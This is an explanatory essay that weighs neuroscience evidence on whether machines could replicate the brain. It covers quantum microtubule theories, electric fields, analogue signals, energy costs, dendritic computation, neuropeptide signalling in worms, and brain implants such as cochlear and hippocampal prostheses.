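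Much of the recent experimental work involves tryptophan, a component of proteins that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, measured this in tubulin from pig brains. They estimated that tryptophan re-emitted about 11% of the photons it absorbed when the tubulin was loose, and 16% to 20% when it was assembled into microtubules. They attribute the increase to *superradiance*, in which many molecules emit light collectively. They calculated that bundles with more than 100,000 tryptophans would show far stronger collective states, but did not measure any.

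Quantum computing would require much more than a collective response to a laboratory lamp. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, which is sympathetic to Orch OR, an earlier experiment found that absorbed energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through a microtubule. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres respectively. Tubulin, the building block of microtubules, is about 8 nanometres long, so the energy travelled less than the length of one unit, whereas Orch OR needs billions of units to act together. In the simulations in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), coherence spread across an entire microtubule when its structure was perfectly regular, but broke up into patches when the simulations included realistic disorder.

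Other evidence comes from anaesthesia. If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules should delay their effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight rats epothilone B and found that they took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that turns them upright. The loss of this reflex is a standard sign of unconsciousness.

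All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, however, and rats may become more tolerant of an anaesthetic with repeated exposure. Four other rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds over a longer series of sessions. Khan and colleagues estimate that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the drug group's delay, but this is hard to confirm with eight rats and no parallel control group. Even if the drug caused the whole delay, the result would show only that microtubules matter for anaesthesia. Microtubules also carry materials around the neuron, and disrupting that transport could affect consciousness without any quantum computing.

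Wiest, who also worked on the rat experiment, is more optimistic in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). The paper cites faint magnetic resonance signals in time with the heartbeat as evidence of a large-scale entangled state in living human brains, in which many particles share a single quantum state. Critics think pulsing blood and tissue could produce these signals, and Ma and Wang found no published independent replication.

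The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different site for quantum effects, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms inside small clusters of calcium phosphate. Nuclei are better isolated than ions, so Fisher expects their coherence to last for seconds or longer. If he is right, replacing ordinary calcium with calcium-43, which has a magnetic nucleus, might affect the brain. When researchers injected both kinds into the brains of anaesthetised mice, each lightened the anaesthesia by about the same amount. Nobody has directly observed entangled nuclei in such clusters.

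*Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (Gassab, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes microtubules as interesting but unresolved, and the idea that they perform quantum computations for thought as speculative. *What is quantum biology?* (Scholes and Fleming, 2026) likewise says that the proposed role in consciousness has yet to be verified experimentally. Measuring coherence directly would be a clearer test. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which favours such measurements, predicts that anaesthetics should reversibly weaken microtubules' collective light emission, and more strongly at higher doses.

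### What a quantum brain would require of a machine

Quantum physics matters to the brain's chemistry. In some enzymes, hydrogen nuclei "tunnel" through an energy barrier that they could not cross under classical physics. Researchers can tell because the reaction slows sharply when they replace the hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier isotope. But a simulation of the cell may need only the resulting reaction rate, which a programmer can enter as a number. An objector needs evidence that some brain function depends on quantum coherence that no such number could summarise.

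If evidence showed that the brain relies on large coherent quantum states, emulating it on an ordinary digital computer would be practically impossible, but engineers could use a quantum computer instead. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. Describing 50 qubits can take about 10¹⁵ numbers, and describing 300 can take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

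A standard quantum computer would not satisfy Penrose, since it can only compute what a Turing machine could compute given enough time. If gravitational collapse really gives the brain a non-computable ability, the machine would have to use the same kind of collapse. That would be a new sort of device, but tubulin is ordinary matter, and the theory does not explain why only living cells could arrange matter in that way.

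### Electric fields

Neurons usually influence one another through synapses, but the currents they produce also create an electric field in the surrounding fluid. *Ephaptic coupling* is the influence of that field on nearby neurons. Campero and colleagues cite an experiment in which one cell in the cerebellum briefly inhibited its neighbours in this way when it became active.

Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller argued in 2023 that electric fields also help the brain hold memories. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember a location briefly before looking towards it. The exact neurons that maintain a memory change from one trial to the next, but Miller thinks the field they jointly produce remains stable. He and Pinotsis inferred from their statistical models that the neurons' activity produces the field and the field in turn guides that activity. The inference is indirect,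 because the same currents produce both the field and the recorded signals. A stronger test would change the field without directly changing the neurons' firing, then check whether the memory changed.

If they are right, a model containing only synapses leaves out part of the mechanism of memory, but modellers can add that part. In a uniform fluid, a current I spreading out from a point produces a voltage of I/(4πσr) at a distance r, where σ is the fluid's conductivity. With σ at 0.3 siemens per metre, a current of one nanoampere produces about 5 microvolts at a distance of 50 micrometres. This is tiny compared with the roughly 100 millivolts of a spike, but thousands of neurons acting together can produce a much larger effect. A program can add up these contributions at every step and adjust each neuron accordingly. Real tissue is less uniform, so the calculation takes more computing, but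 the principle is the same.

An implant has to produce an electric field, not just calculate one, if neighbouring neurons respond to the field of the tissue it replaces. Electrodes can produce a field, although matching the detailed shape of the original might be difficult.

The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden makes the stronger claim that the brain's electromagnetic field is the seat of consciousness. Different neurons handle colours, sounds and places, but people experience them together, and he thinks a field can unite them because it is a single physical thing. He uses this unity to explain why people can consciously do only one or a few things at a time. He accepts that neurons process much of the brain's information in the usual way, but predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious.

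On this theory, a simulated field, like the simulated forest fire, would be a set of numbers without the physical effect. Kanai and Ma, who defend the possibility of conscious simulations, concede that a digital simulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields. The objection would not apply to a machine that generated a suitable physical field. Every working circuit has a field, so McFadden's reason for excluding conventional computers must be that their fields are not organised in the right way or do not influence the computation. Engineers could try to change both.

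The evidence for the theory is limited. Campero and colleagues describe a finding that visual neurons fired in synchrony only when an animal attended to what it saw. Synchronised neurons produce a stronger field, but they also have a stronger effect on any neuron that receives signals from several of them at once. The finding therefore does not show which of the two effects matters.

### Continuous signals

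A digital computer works with separate values, while a neuron's voltage can vary smoothly. Turing granted in 1950 that the nervous system is not a digital machine and that a small error in the size of one nerve impulse could make a large difference to the next. He replied that a digital machine could still imitate the answers of a differential analyser, an analog computer, well enough. Biological noise strengthens this reply because it can mask the small voltage differences that a digital machine would round off.

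Suppose a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts, with random noise of about 1 millivolt. A value of 40.2 millivolts is practically indistinguishable from 40.3, because noise could account for the difference. The range therefore contains about 100 distinguishable levels. Since log₂ 100 is about 6.6, a single reading carries less than 7 bits of information, even though the voltage varies continuously.

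The cell could detect finer differences by averaging. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging 100 readings reduces it to 0.1 millivolts, giving about 1,000 levels, or 10 bits. A computer can easily match that with a 16-bit number, which has 65,536 levels. Over the same range, each step would be about 0.0015 millivolts, hundreds of times smaller than the original noise. If the noise does something useful, the modeller can add random noise of the right size.

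Signal timing is also continuous. Campero and colleagues mention smell as a case where the exact timing of spikes may matter as well as their number. A simulation would then need short time steps, but not infinitely short ones, because noise blurs spike timing too. Noise also makes it hard to see how the brain could use the non-computable waves of Pour-El and Richards, which require unlimited precision.

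Campero and colleagues explain the philosopher Corey Maley's argument that a system is analogue because it represents larger quantities by larger physical quantities, not because it is continuous. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, whereas a digital display shows "30" at the same height as "10". Someone who thinks consciousness depends on analogue representation will not be persuaded by a digital model, however precise it is. But this would be a reason to build analogue machines.

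Analogue machines already have practical advantages. The current through a component equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance. If 0.2 volts is applied across a conductance of 3 microsiemens and 0.1 volts across one of 5 microsiemens, and the two outputs are joined, the combined current is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 microamperes. The circuit has performed two multiplications and an addition, the basic calculation of a point neuron, with very few components. A digital chip has to switch many transistors to get the same answer. However, the analogue answer is less exact and varies with temperature and small manufacturing differences.

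### Energy and mortal computation

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Paul Thagard argues from energy use that thinking is not independent of its material, because all real information processing requires energy and the amount depends on what the processor is made of. He says people should stop assuming such independence when they predict intelligent machines or the transfer of minds into computers.

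The premises are true, but the conclusion is ambiguous. A clerk and a laptop use very different amounts of energy to carry out merge sort, yet both produce a sorted list, so the material affects the energy used but not the result. An animal's brain that needed a hundred times as much food might never have evolved, but a machine connected to a power station does not face that limit.

One estimate is that running a human-scale brain model would take 10¹⁹ operations per second, although the figure depends heavily on the level of detail. Dividing it by a machine's efficiency, in operations per joule, gives the power needed in watts. The efficiencies below are approximate and leave out cooling and much of the energy a real simulation would use to move data.

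| Hardware | Operations per joule | Power for 10¹⁹ operations per second | Compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient supercomputer, high-precision arithmetic | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 140 megawatts | 7 million times as much |
| Leading AI chip, low-precision arithmetic | 5 × 10¹² | 2 megawatts | 100,000 times as much |
| Hypothetical machine as frugal as a brain | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 20 watts | the same |

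At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a model at 2 megawatts costs $200 an hour. That is far too much for a household robot but not for a research project. Chirimuuta suspects that the model would have to track every relevant molecule. If so, it would need vastly more operations and become prohibitively expensive to run.

Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. At that limit, a machine running on 20 watts could erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or about 670 bits for each of the 10¹⁹ operations. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer anywhere near this limit, but the limit does not rule out a machine as energy-efficient as the brain. Thagard's argument therefore identifies a serious practical difficulty but does not show that such a machine is impossible.

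In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested no longer requiring every chip to behave identically. Engineers go to great lengths to make chips behave the same way so that any of them can run the same program. Such a program is "immortal" because it survives the loss of any particular machine. Without this requirement, cheap analogue hardware could learn to make use of its own irregularities, which would save a lot of energy and manufacturing cost. Hinton called this *mortal computation* because the connection strengths one device had learned would be useless in another whose components differed slightly, so what it had learned would be lost when it failed.

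If brains compute in this way, copying only the strengths of a person's synapses into a standard chip would probably not get that person's memories to work. The copy would also have to include the peculiarities of each cell, which would make it much harder to emulate a particular person but no harder to build a thinking machine. Hinton was proposing a way to build such a machine, and he suggested that a new device could learn from an old one by imitating its responses, much as a student learns from a teacher.

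Neuromorphic chips already save energy in some of the ways the brain does. A conventional computer uses much of its energy moving numbers between memory and processor, whereas many neuromorphic designs keep the two together, as a synapse does. Many also compute only when a spike arrives. If a neuron fires twice a second, a simulation with one-millisecond steps may update it 1,000 times, while an event-driven chip sends only two spikes. Some designs also use analogue circuits. These savings are greatest when the model neurons are simple, so they depend on how much of a real neuron's detail the chip can safely leave out.

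## Laboratory evidence on how much of a neuron's detail matters

The simplest neuromorphic chips use point neurons, which just add up their inputs and fire. The strongest objection from neuroscience is that real neurons do far more than this. Experiments can show that a detail missing from the simple model changes what a neuron or circuit does. That doesn't necessarily mean a machine must copy the detail molecule by molecule, because a simpler mechanism might have the same effect.

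### Calculations inside the dendrites

Many synapses contain NMDA receptors, channels that let charge into the cell only if the neurotransmitter glutamate arrives while the nearby membrane is already excited. Magnesium ions block the channels when the membrane is at rest. Several neighbouring synapses active together can therefore set off a surge in their branch that none could cause alone. A point neuron has no branches, so it has no equivalent of this surge.

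Beniaguev, Segev and London, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how much complexity this adds. They fed heavy synaptic input into a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large neuron of the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output millisecond by millisecond. In these networks, each layer of simple units combines the results of the layer before.

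| Neuron to imitate | Network that reproduced its output |
|---|---|
| Point neuron | One hidden layer with a single unit |
| Detailed pyramidal cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer |
| The same cell with NMDA receptors | Seven layers |

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gives the final range as five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, puts the network's size at about 600 to 900 point neurons. The number of layers depends on how accurate the copy has to be. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, four layers do almost as well as seven. *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts that Poirazi and Mel needed only two in 2003, but studies of that period predicted a neuron's average firing rate instead of the timing of each spike.

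Beniaguev and colleagues imitated a simulated neuron, but experiments on living cells point the same way. French researchers used lasers to release glutamate at chosen places on single neurons, with some places standing for shapes and others for colours. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* reports that the neurons solved a task that required them to respond only when a shape came with a colour. With two shapes and two colours, no point neuron can do this. If it fires for the first shape with the first colour and the second shape with the second colour, the four inputs must add up to at least twice its threshold. The pair of shapes and the pair of colours use the same four inputs, so at least one of those pairs must also reach the threshold and make the neuron fire wrongly.

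In August 2026 Scientific American described recordings from living animals in which dendrites seemed to compute on their own. Their activity sometimes preserved traces of the past or preceded activity in the cell body. *What can a neuron compute* (2026), a follow-up from the Jerusalem group, trained model neurons on tasks of increasing difficulty. Harder tasks used more of the dendrites' special channels, and performance fell markedly when the researchers removed those channels or collapsed the branches. The paper makes predictions about living brains, so it is still unknown how much of this capacity brains use. Another study from the group, announced in July in BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), attributes some of the complexity of human cortical neurons to the shape of their dendrites and the behaviour of their synapses.

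All this is strong evidence against equating one biological neuron with one artificial unit. It is much weaker evidence that machines can't replicate the brain, because in the original experiment a network of simple units reproduced what the detailed cell model did. Imitating neurons this way does require more computation, though. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable numbers, and using each of them once per simulated millisecond takes about 9 billion multiplications a second. Doing this separately for 86 billion neurons would take about 8 × 10²⁰ a second, roughly 80 times the estimate of 10¹⁹ operations per second for a human-scale model. At the efficiency of a leading AI chip, that would require 160 megawatts instead of 2. The real figure should be lower, since many neurons are far smaller than these pyramidal cells and nobody has shown that each one needs a seven-layer copy.

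### Signals that bypass the wiring

A connectome shows synapses, but neurons can also signal to cells they don't touch by releasing chemicals into the surrounding fluid. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) looked for the effects of such signals in the worm whose connectome researchers know best.

The researchers engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and fluoresce more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 passed a strict test for a reliable response.

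The team then simulated the responses expected from the wiring map, using synapse counts to set each connection's strength and gene expression to set its sign (excitatory or inhibitory). Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more strongly. Over all the pairs, however, the predicted sizes fitted the data worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strengths and signs to suit the data improved the fit, but it was still poor.

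Part of the mismatch comes from neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that many neurons release outside synapses. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this release. Fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the responses matched the wiring map somewhat better. In 53 pairs, one neuron reliably responded to the other in ordinary worms but reliably did not in the mutants, which makes these pairs candidates for signalling entirely outside synapses. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs. For example, the neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, and they are weak, yet stimulating it activated three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or vanished.

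The worms were immobilised, and the added genes had slowed their average speed to 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Neuropeptides may also matter less on short timescales in mammals, because they have further to diffuse in a larger brain. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could explain some of the disagreement, but not why RID's effects depend on a protein for releasing peptides.

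From the same experiment, the researchers worked out a mathematical function for each connected pair that converts the first neuron's activity into the second's. A simulation built from these functions predicted which neurons are active together in undisturbed worms better than the wiring-based models did. It included the peptides' measured effects but not the peptides themselves. So the atlas is strong evidence that nobody can emulate even a worm from its wiring alone, but someone who also had such recordings might not need to track the molecules.

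### Rosa Cao's argument from entangled functions

The philosopher Rosa Cao thinks the problem is more fundamental than a list of missing signals. Hilary Putnam had supposed in 1967 that creatures with very different physical make-ups almost certainly share some psychological states. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao accepts that a mental state is defined by what it does, but argues that the brain's functions themselves severely restrict which materials could perform them.

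Cao argues that a silicon replacement for a single neuron would have to do more than send the right spikes. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that acts as a neurotransmitter and passes freely through cell membranes. As Seth summarises her argument in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the replacement would therefore have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. Cao adds that the changes a signal makes inside a neuron count as part of the neuron's response, since they alter how it will respond next time.

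Many of the brain's molecules also do several jobs. Cells use ATP to carry energy, but a passage from Cao that the forum post *Is the mind a program?* quotes lists its other roles:

- Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that are a type of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), pass waves of calcium activity to one another by means of ATP, and these waves affect neurons.
- Outside cells, ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits spiking and seems to be a main cause of the need for sleep.
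- Inside neurons, ATP is a source of cyclic AMP, which can change the response to later signals in under a second.

Astrocytes also do more than support neurons. Cao cites work showing that they help regulate synapses and, in fruit flies, directly control startle responses and movement guided by chemicals.

Cao thinks evolution made this overlap likely. Natural selection reuses what is already there, and later features come to depend on earlier ones, which the philosopher William Wimsatt called *generative entrenchment*. The more a molecule's other effects matter, the harder it is to replace the molecule with something that has only one effect. Experimenters meet this problem when they take neurons out of the brain. In culture, the cells make unusual sets of receptors, and in slices of tissue they fall into rhythms rarely seen in a living animal. As an illustration, Cao says that probably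 no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does, even though being greyish-pink is not one of the brain's functions.

She also doesn't think simulation would easily solve this problem. Simulating two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computing, so simulating the brain's chemistry that way may be impossible with the time and space available in our world.

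Cao has shown that a chip with the right electrical inputs and outputs would not fully replace a neuron. But the objection about "an infeasible number of places" is more convincing for a physical implant than for an emulation, which could treat nitric oxide as a concentration that varies through space. Dividing a 1.2-litre brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide gives 1.2 trillion cubes. Updating each one a thousand times a second, at ten operations per update, would take about 10¹⁶ operations per second, a thousandth of the estimate for the whole model. If cells respond to differences across a single micrometre, there would be a thousand times as many cubes and each would need more frequent updates, so the gas alone could require more computation than everything else. Whether the emulation is feasible therefore depends on how fine a difference in concentration across space cells respond to,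 and Cao's argument does not include that measurement.

Functions that are entangled in the body can sometimes be separated in a machine, too. Blood carries both oxygen and heat, but a heart-lung machine adds the oxygen in one part and controls the temperature in another. Cao could fairly answer that the brain has far more such functions than blood does. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because fewer of the brain's functions matter there. Her argument is about the whole collection of functions that make up an ordinary mental life.

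### Spikes that protect the cell

Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some spikes exist to keep the neuron healthy. If they are right, signalling would be hard to separate from survival.

Mitochondria, the structures that make most of a cell's ATP, pass electrons along a chain of proteins and use the energy to turn ADP into ATP. If the cell stops using ATP, ADP runs short and the chain stalls. Electrons then leak out and form reactive oxygen species, which are toxic in high doses. A spike uses ATP, which restores the supply of ADP and lets the chain run again. Chintaluri and Vogels suggest that quiet neurons sometimes fire for this reason, which would explain part of the "spontaneous" activity that neuroscientists observe almost everywhere in nervous systems.

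The paper presents a hypothesis and explores it in computer models, so Seth overstates the case when he cites it as showing that some spikes have this role. Researchers have seen the build-up from low energy use in other kinds of cell, but not yet in neurons. The best support comes from sleep-controlling neurons in fruit flies, where the chemistry of reactive oxygen alters a potassium channel and the cells fire faster. A direct test would be to silence neurons that normally fire on their own, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. If the hypothesis is right, their ATP and reactive oxygen should rise, and they should die sooner.

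Even if the hypothesis is right, the models that support it show that a machine may be able to reproduce the effect with little computation. Chintaluri and Vogels built a network of 10,000 point neurons, without mitochondria, and gave each neuron an extra current controlled by a running tally of its energy use. When they switched off the outside input, activity died away and then restarted by itself, in bursts whose lengths followed a pattern seen in real tissue. A later paper, *Mitochondrial Ca2+ efflux controls neuronal metabolism and long-term memory across species*, likewise represents the relevant metabolism with eight equations. A silicon neuron has no reactive oxygen to get rid of, but it would still have to send the extra spikes if other neurons have come to rely on them.

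### Different circuits, the same rhythm

No copy will match a neuron in every respect, and Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a "perfect functional duplicate" makes sense. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the copy, the two systems are only functionally similar to some degree. Chalmers has replied that a copy is good enough if its errors stay within the neurons' own noise. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change every time they operate, so small differences will add up. Whether these differences matter depends on how well living circuits tolerate differences in their parts.

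The evidence on how much of a neuron's detail matters comes largely from a circuit in the crustacean stomach that Eve Marder studied. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit, varying the cells' properties and the strengths of the synapses. Many very different combinations produced similar rhythms. Neuroscientists call it *degeneracy* when different arrangements of parts do the same job.

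Later models produced similar results. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, the researchers collected model circuits in which the three types of neuron started and stopped firing in the same order, with similar timing. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 adjustable quantities still varied over more than 94% of the range allowed. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* searched a model with 31 adjustable quantities and examined how a change in one can compensate for a change in another.

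Because of this compensation, somebody copying a circuit cannot simply use typical values for everything, although they may not need the exact values of any particular animal. Suppose a rhythm is normal whenever two conductances multiply to 4. Values of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1, but each conductance then averages 2.5, and 2.5 times 2.5 is 6.25.

Degeneracy also does not mean that whole kinds of detail are dispensable. The 2004 search varied the strengths of ion channels but did not test what would happen without any. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* uses a version of the same model in which each cell has nine kinds of current. The model's cells have no branches, however, so modellers can leave out the dendrites, at least for this rhythm. Circuits that look identical can also respond differently to a disturbance. *Mapping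 circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a rhythmic network, which shifts the timing of its cells by amounts that depend on hidden differences in their connections. A replica that matched only the undisturbed rhythm might go wrong when the temperature changed or a drug was added.

### Testing whether detail can be left out

A higher-level description of a system is *informationally closed* if adding finer detail would not improve its predictions of the higher-level future. It is *causally closed* if intervening at the higher level determines the higher-level outcome as well as intervening on the details would. Programmers can ignore transistors because engineers build computers so that a description of the software has both properties. Rosas and colleagues formalized these ideas mathematically in *Software in the natural world* (2024).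 According to *Emergence* (2025), they showed that the two kinds of closure are equivalent.

A toy neuron shows how the test works. It is always rested, firing or tired. After firing, it is tired for one step and then rested, and when rested it has an even chance of firing at the next step. Someone who records only whether it is firing can't tell "tired" from "rested". After a silent step, their best estimate of the chance of a spike is one in three, but the true chance is zero if the neuron is tired and one in two if it is rested. The record is therefore not closed, but the observer can close it without measuring any chemistry. If they also note whether the neuron fired one step earlier, they can tell the two silent states apart and predict as well as anyone could.

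Seth warns against assuming that brains are closed at any convenient level, since evolution, unlike an engineer, had no reason to keep the levels separate. *Is the mind a program?* goes further and concludes that no description simple enough to run on a computer is likely to be closed. The post argues that so many molecules might influence spiking that some of them probably matter. One reader replied that even a laptop with a wiring fault fails a strict test of closure, and the author agreed that closure comes in degrees. Another reader suggested that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error. Listing possible influences cannot settle the question without measuring how large they are.

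To apply the test to a brain, researchers would have to:

1. Choose the higher-level variables, such as the spikes of every neuron in a region, and the outcome to predict, such as whether a mouse remembers a location.
2. Record those variables together with finer details, such as nitric oxide, astrocyte activity and the voltage in each dendrite.
3. Build the best predictor they can from the history of spikes alone, build another that also uses the details, and compare the two on new data.
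4. Change the details while holding the spikes fixed, and check whether later activity differs.

Nobody can yet do this for a whole brain, and an incomplete recording could mislead, because an unrecorded neuron's influence would look like a failure of closure. The worm atlas comes closest to the fourth step. Removing one protein changed how activity spread, so a description of the wiring alone is not closed. For a description based on spikes, extra detail would matter much to an emulator only if the gain from it exceeded the same animal's variation between trials.

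Good predictions at the higher level can also hide complexity below. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, discusses another team's finding that simple, direct dependencies on relatively few other neurons account for more than 90% of the uncertainty in a neuron's output in mouse recordings, and for 62% in *C. elegans*. This is weaker support for point neurons than it looks, because a cell whose inputs interact can produce a similar result. Dehghani constructs a model cell with two branches and three inputs on each. It fires 6% of the time by default, 46% if all three inputs on one branch are active, and 86% if all six are. A model that gives each input its own separate effect captures only 55% of the information the inputs carry about firing. The same kind of model, applied to a single summary at the cell body, captures 98.9% of the information that summary carries. The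 cell is equally complex in both cases, but the summary has discarded most of the evidence of how the inputs interact.

For that reason, Dehghani says the right level of detail depends on the observation and the disturbance a researcher cares about. A model built from spikes might predict a mouse's memory very well on an ordinary day. But caffeine works by blocking adenosine receptors, so if the mouse were given caffeine, the model could fail unless it included adenosine or at least its effects.

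## Single mechanisms already reproduced in implants and artificial networks

Engineers can also learn which details of a mechanism matter by building a device that omits some of them and seeing which functions it restores. People have lived with such devices for decades.

### Cochlear implants

The cochlea, a coiled organ in the inner ear, sorts sounds by pitch. Each frequency shakes a different place along a membrane, and hair cells there turn the shaking into signals in the auditory nerve. A cochlear implant does the hair cells' work in people who have lost them. *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* describes the usual design:

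1. A processor divides the incoming sound into 12 to 22 frequency channels.
2. In each channel it extracts the *envelope*, the relatively slow rise and fall in loudness, and mostly discards the *fine structure*, the rapid vibration underneath.
3. It converts each envelope into electrical pulses, which are stronger when the sound is louder.
4. An electrode at the matching place in the cochlea delivers the pulses to the nerve.

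The pulses usually come at a fixed rate, whatever the pitch. Steady tones of 1,000 and 1,001 hertz fall in the same channel and have the same flat envelope, so they produce nearly identical pulses. Yet the best listeners with normal hearing can tell apart tones that differ by less than a tenth of a percent, according to *Computational Modeling of Synchrony in the Auditory Nerve*.

An implant that delivers about 1,500 pulses per second cannot convey envelope changes faster than about 350 hertz, because each cycle needs roughly four pulses. *Limitations on Temporal Processing by Cochlear Implant Users* adds that the processors in the two ears are not synchronised, which makes the tiny timing differences that help people locate sounds unreliable. Swaddiwudhipong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Investigating the Electrical Properties of Different Cochlear Implants* that current also spreads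 through the cochlea and blurs neighbouring channels.

Despite all this, *From Physical Replacement to Biological Symbiosis* reports that multichannel implants raised patients' recognition of sentences in quiet from under 10% to over 80%. Music and tone of voice remain much harder for them. So most of the missing detail is unnecessary for following speech in a quiet room, but some of it matters for hearing a melody. The implant physically replaces one stage of hearing, which lies outside the brain, and it still depends on a living nerve and a brain that learns to interpret the unfamiliar signal.

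### The hippocampal memory prosthesis

Theodore Berger and his colleagues tried to replace a connection in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form new memories. In rats, they chemically damaged the connection from one region of the hippocampus, CA3, to another, CA1. They then bridged it with a chip that recorded spikes in CA3, predicted how CA1 should respond and stimulated CA1 accordingly. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the rats succeeded in over 90% of trials on a memory task with the chip and under 50% without it. For this task at least, it was enough for the chip's model of a neuron to contain little more than a response to incoming spikes, an after-effect of each outgoing spike, some noise and a threshold.

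The human trials were less ambitious because the device assisted the hippocampus without replacing any of it, and the connection from CA3 to CA1 stayed intact. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) fitted a model to each patient's recordings and used it to stimulate CA1 while the patient looked at an image. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) extended the work in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, as did Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) in a paper with almost the same title as the 2018 one.

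| Study | Patients | Stimulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hampson and colleagues, 2018 | 8 | Patterns that a model computed live from CA3 activity | 37% gain in short-term memory, 35% in longer retention |
| Roeder and colleagues, 2022 | 25 | Live patterns, or fixed patterns for each type of image | About 79% correct, against 69% without stimulation and 66% with random or mismatched patterns |
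| Roeder and colleagues, 2024 | 14 | Fixed patterns for each type of image | 9 of 67 combinations of patient and image type improved and 5 worsened; overall, 3 patients improved and 4 worsened |

The random and mismatched patterns are important controls because they should also have helped if any stimulation of the hippocampus improved memory. But the 2022 analysis left out pictures of buildings after a preliminary analysis had shown that the fixed patterns worsened memory for them. The researchers thought the category was badly defined, which may be true, but dropping it after seeing the results makes the average look better. They also concluded that patients with earlier brain injuries benefited more, although in their combined figures the gain over no stimulation was about 15% with or without such an injury.

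The 2024 results are much weaker. Each combination of patient and image type included only six or seven trials with the matching pattern, and the researchers put their chance of detecting a real effect at about 10%. At the usual 5% threshold, 67 comparisons would produce about three "significant" results by luck. Matching patterns improved 9 combinations and worsened 5, which is not very different from mismatched patterns, which improved 7 and worsened 9. Most encouragingly, five of the six patients who had impaired memory and stimulation on both sides of the brain improved on at least one type of image.

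A device can also improve memory without imitating the hippocampus. In *Biomarker-Guided Brain Stimulation for Memory Loss*, researchers trained a program to predict memory lapses in 47 patients. Whenever it predicted one, they stimulated the side of the brain, near the lateral temporal cortex. Memory improved compared with sham stimulation in a double-blind test. Better recall in a patient with an intact hippocampus therefore does not show that a device has reproduced the hippocampus's mechanism. The experiment on rats is better evidence, because the chip had to replace a damaged connection.

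### Artificial neurons that drive living ones

Other engineers are trying to copy single cells. Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells* describes devices that Mark Hersam's team printed from inks containing a semiconductor, graphene and a polymer. The team breaks down only part of the polymer, and current through the device then breaks down more of it, unevenly, until all the current flows through one narrow filament and produces a sudden spike. The device can fire single spikes, steady trains or bursts. When the team applied the device's signals to slices of mouse cerebellum, living neurons fired in response. Earlier artificial neurons had spiked too slowly or too quickly to trigger this response.

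The team published the work in April 2026. *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, in Live Science, quotes Timothée Levi, a bioelectronics researcher who was not involved, as saying that engineers can control living neurons "for a short time but not yet for a long time". Another artificial neuron, from UMass Amherst, runs on 0.1 volts, about the same as a living cell, but its makers describe a direct link to living cells only as a future possibility.

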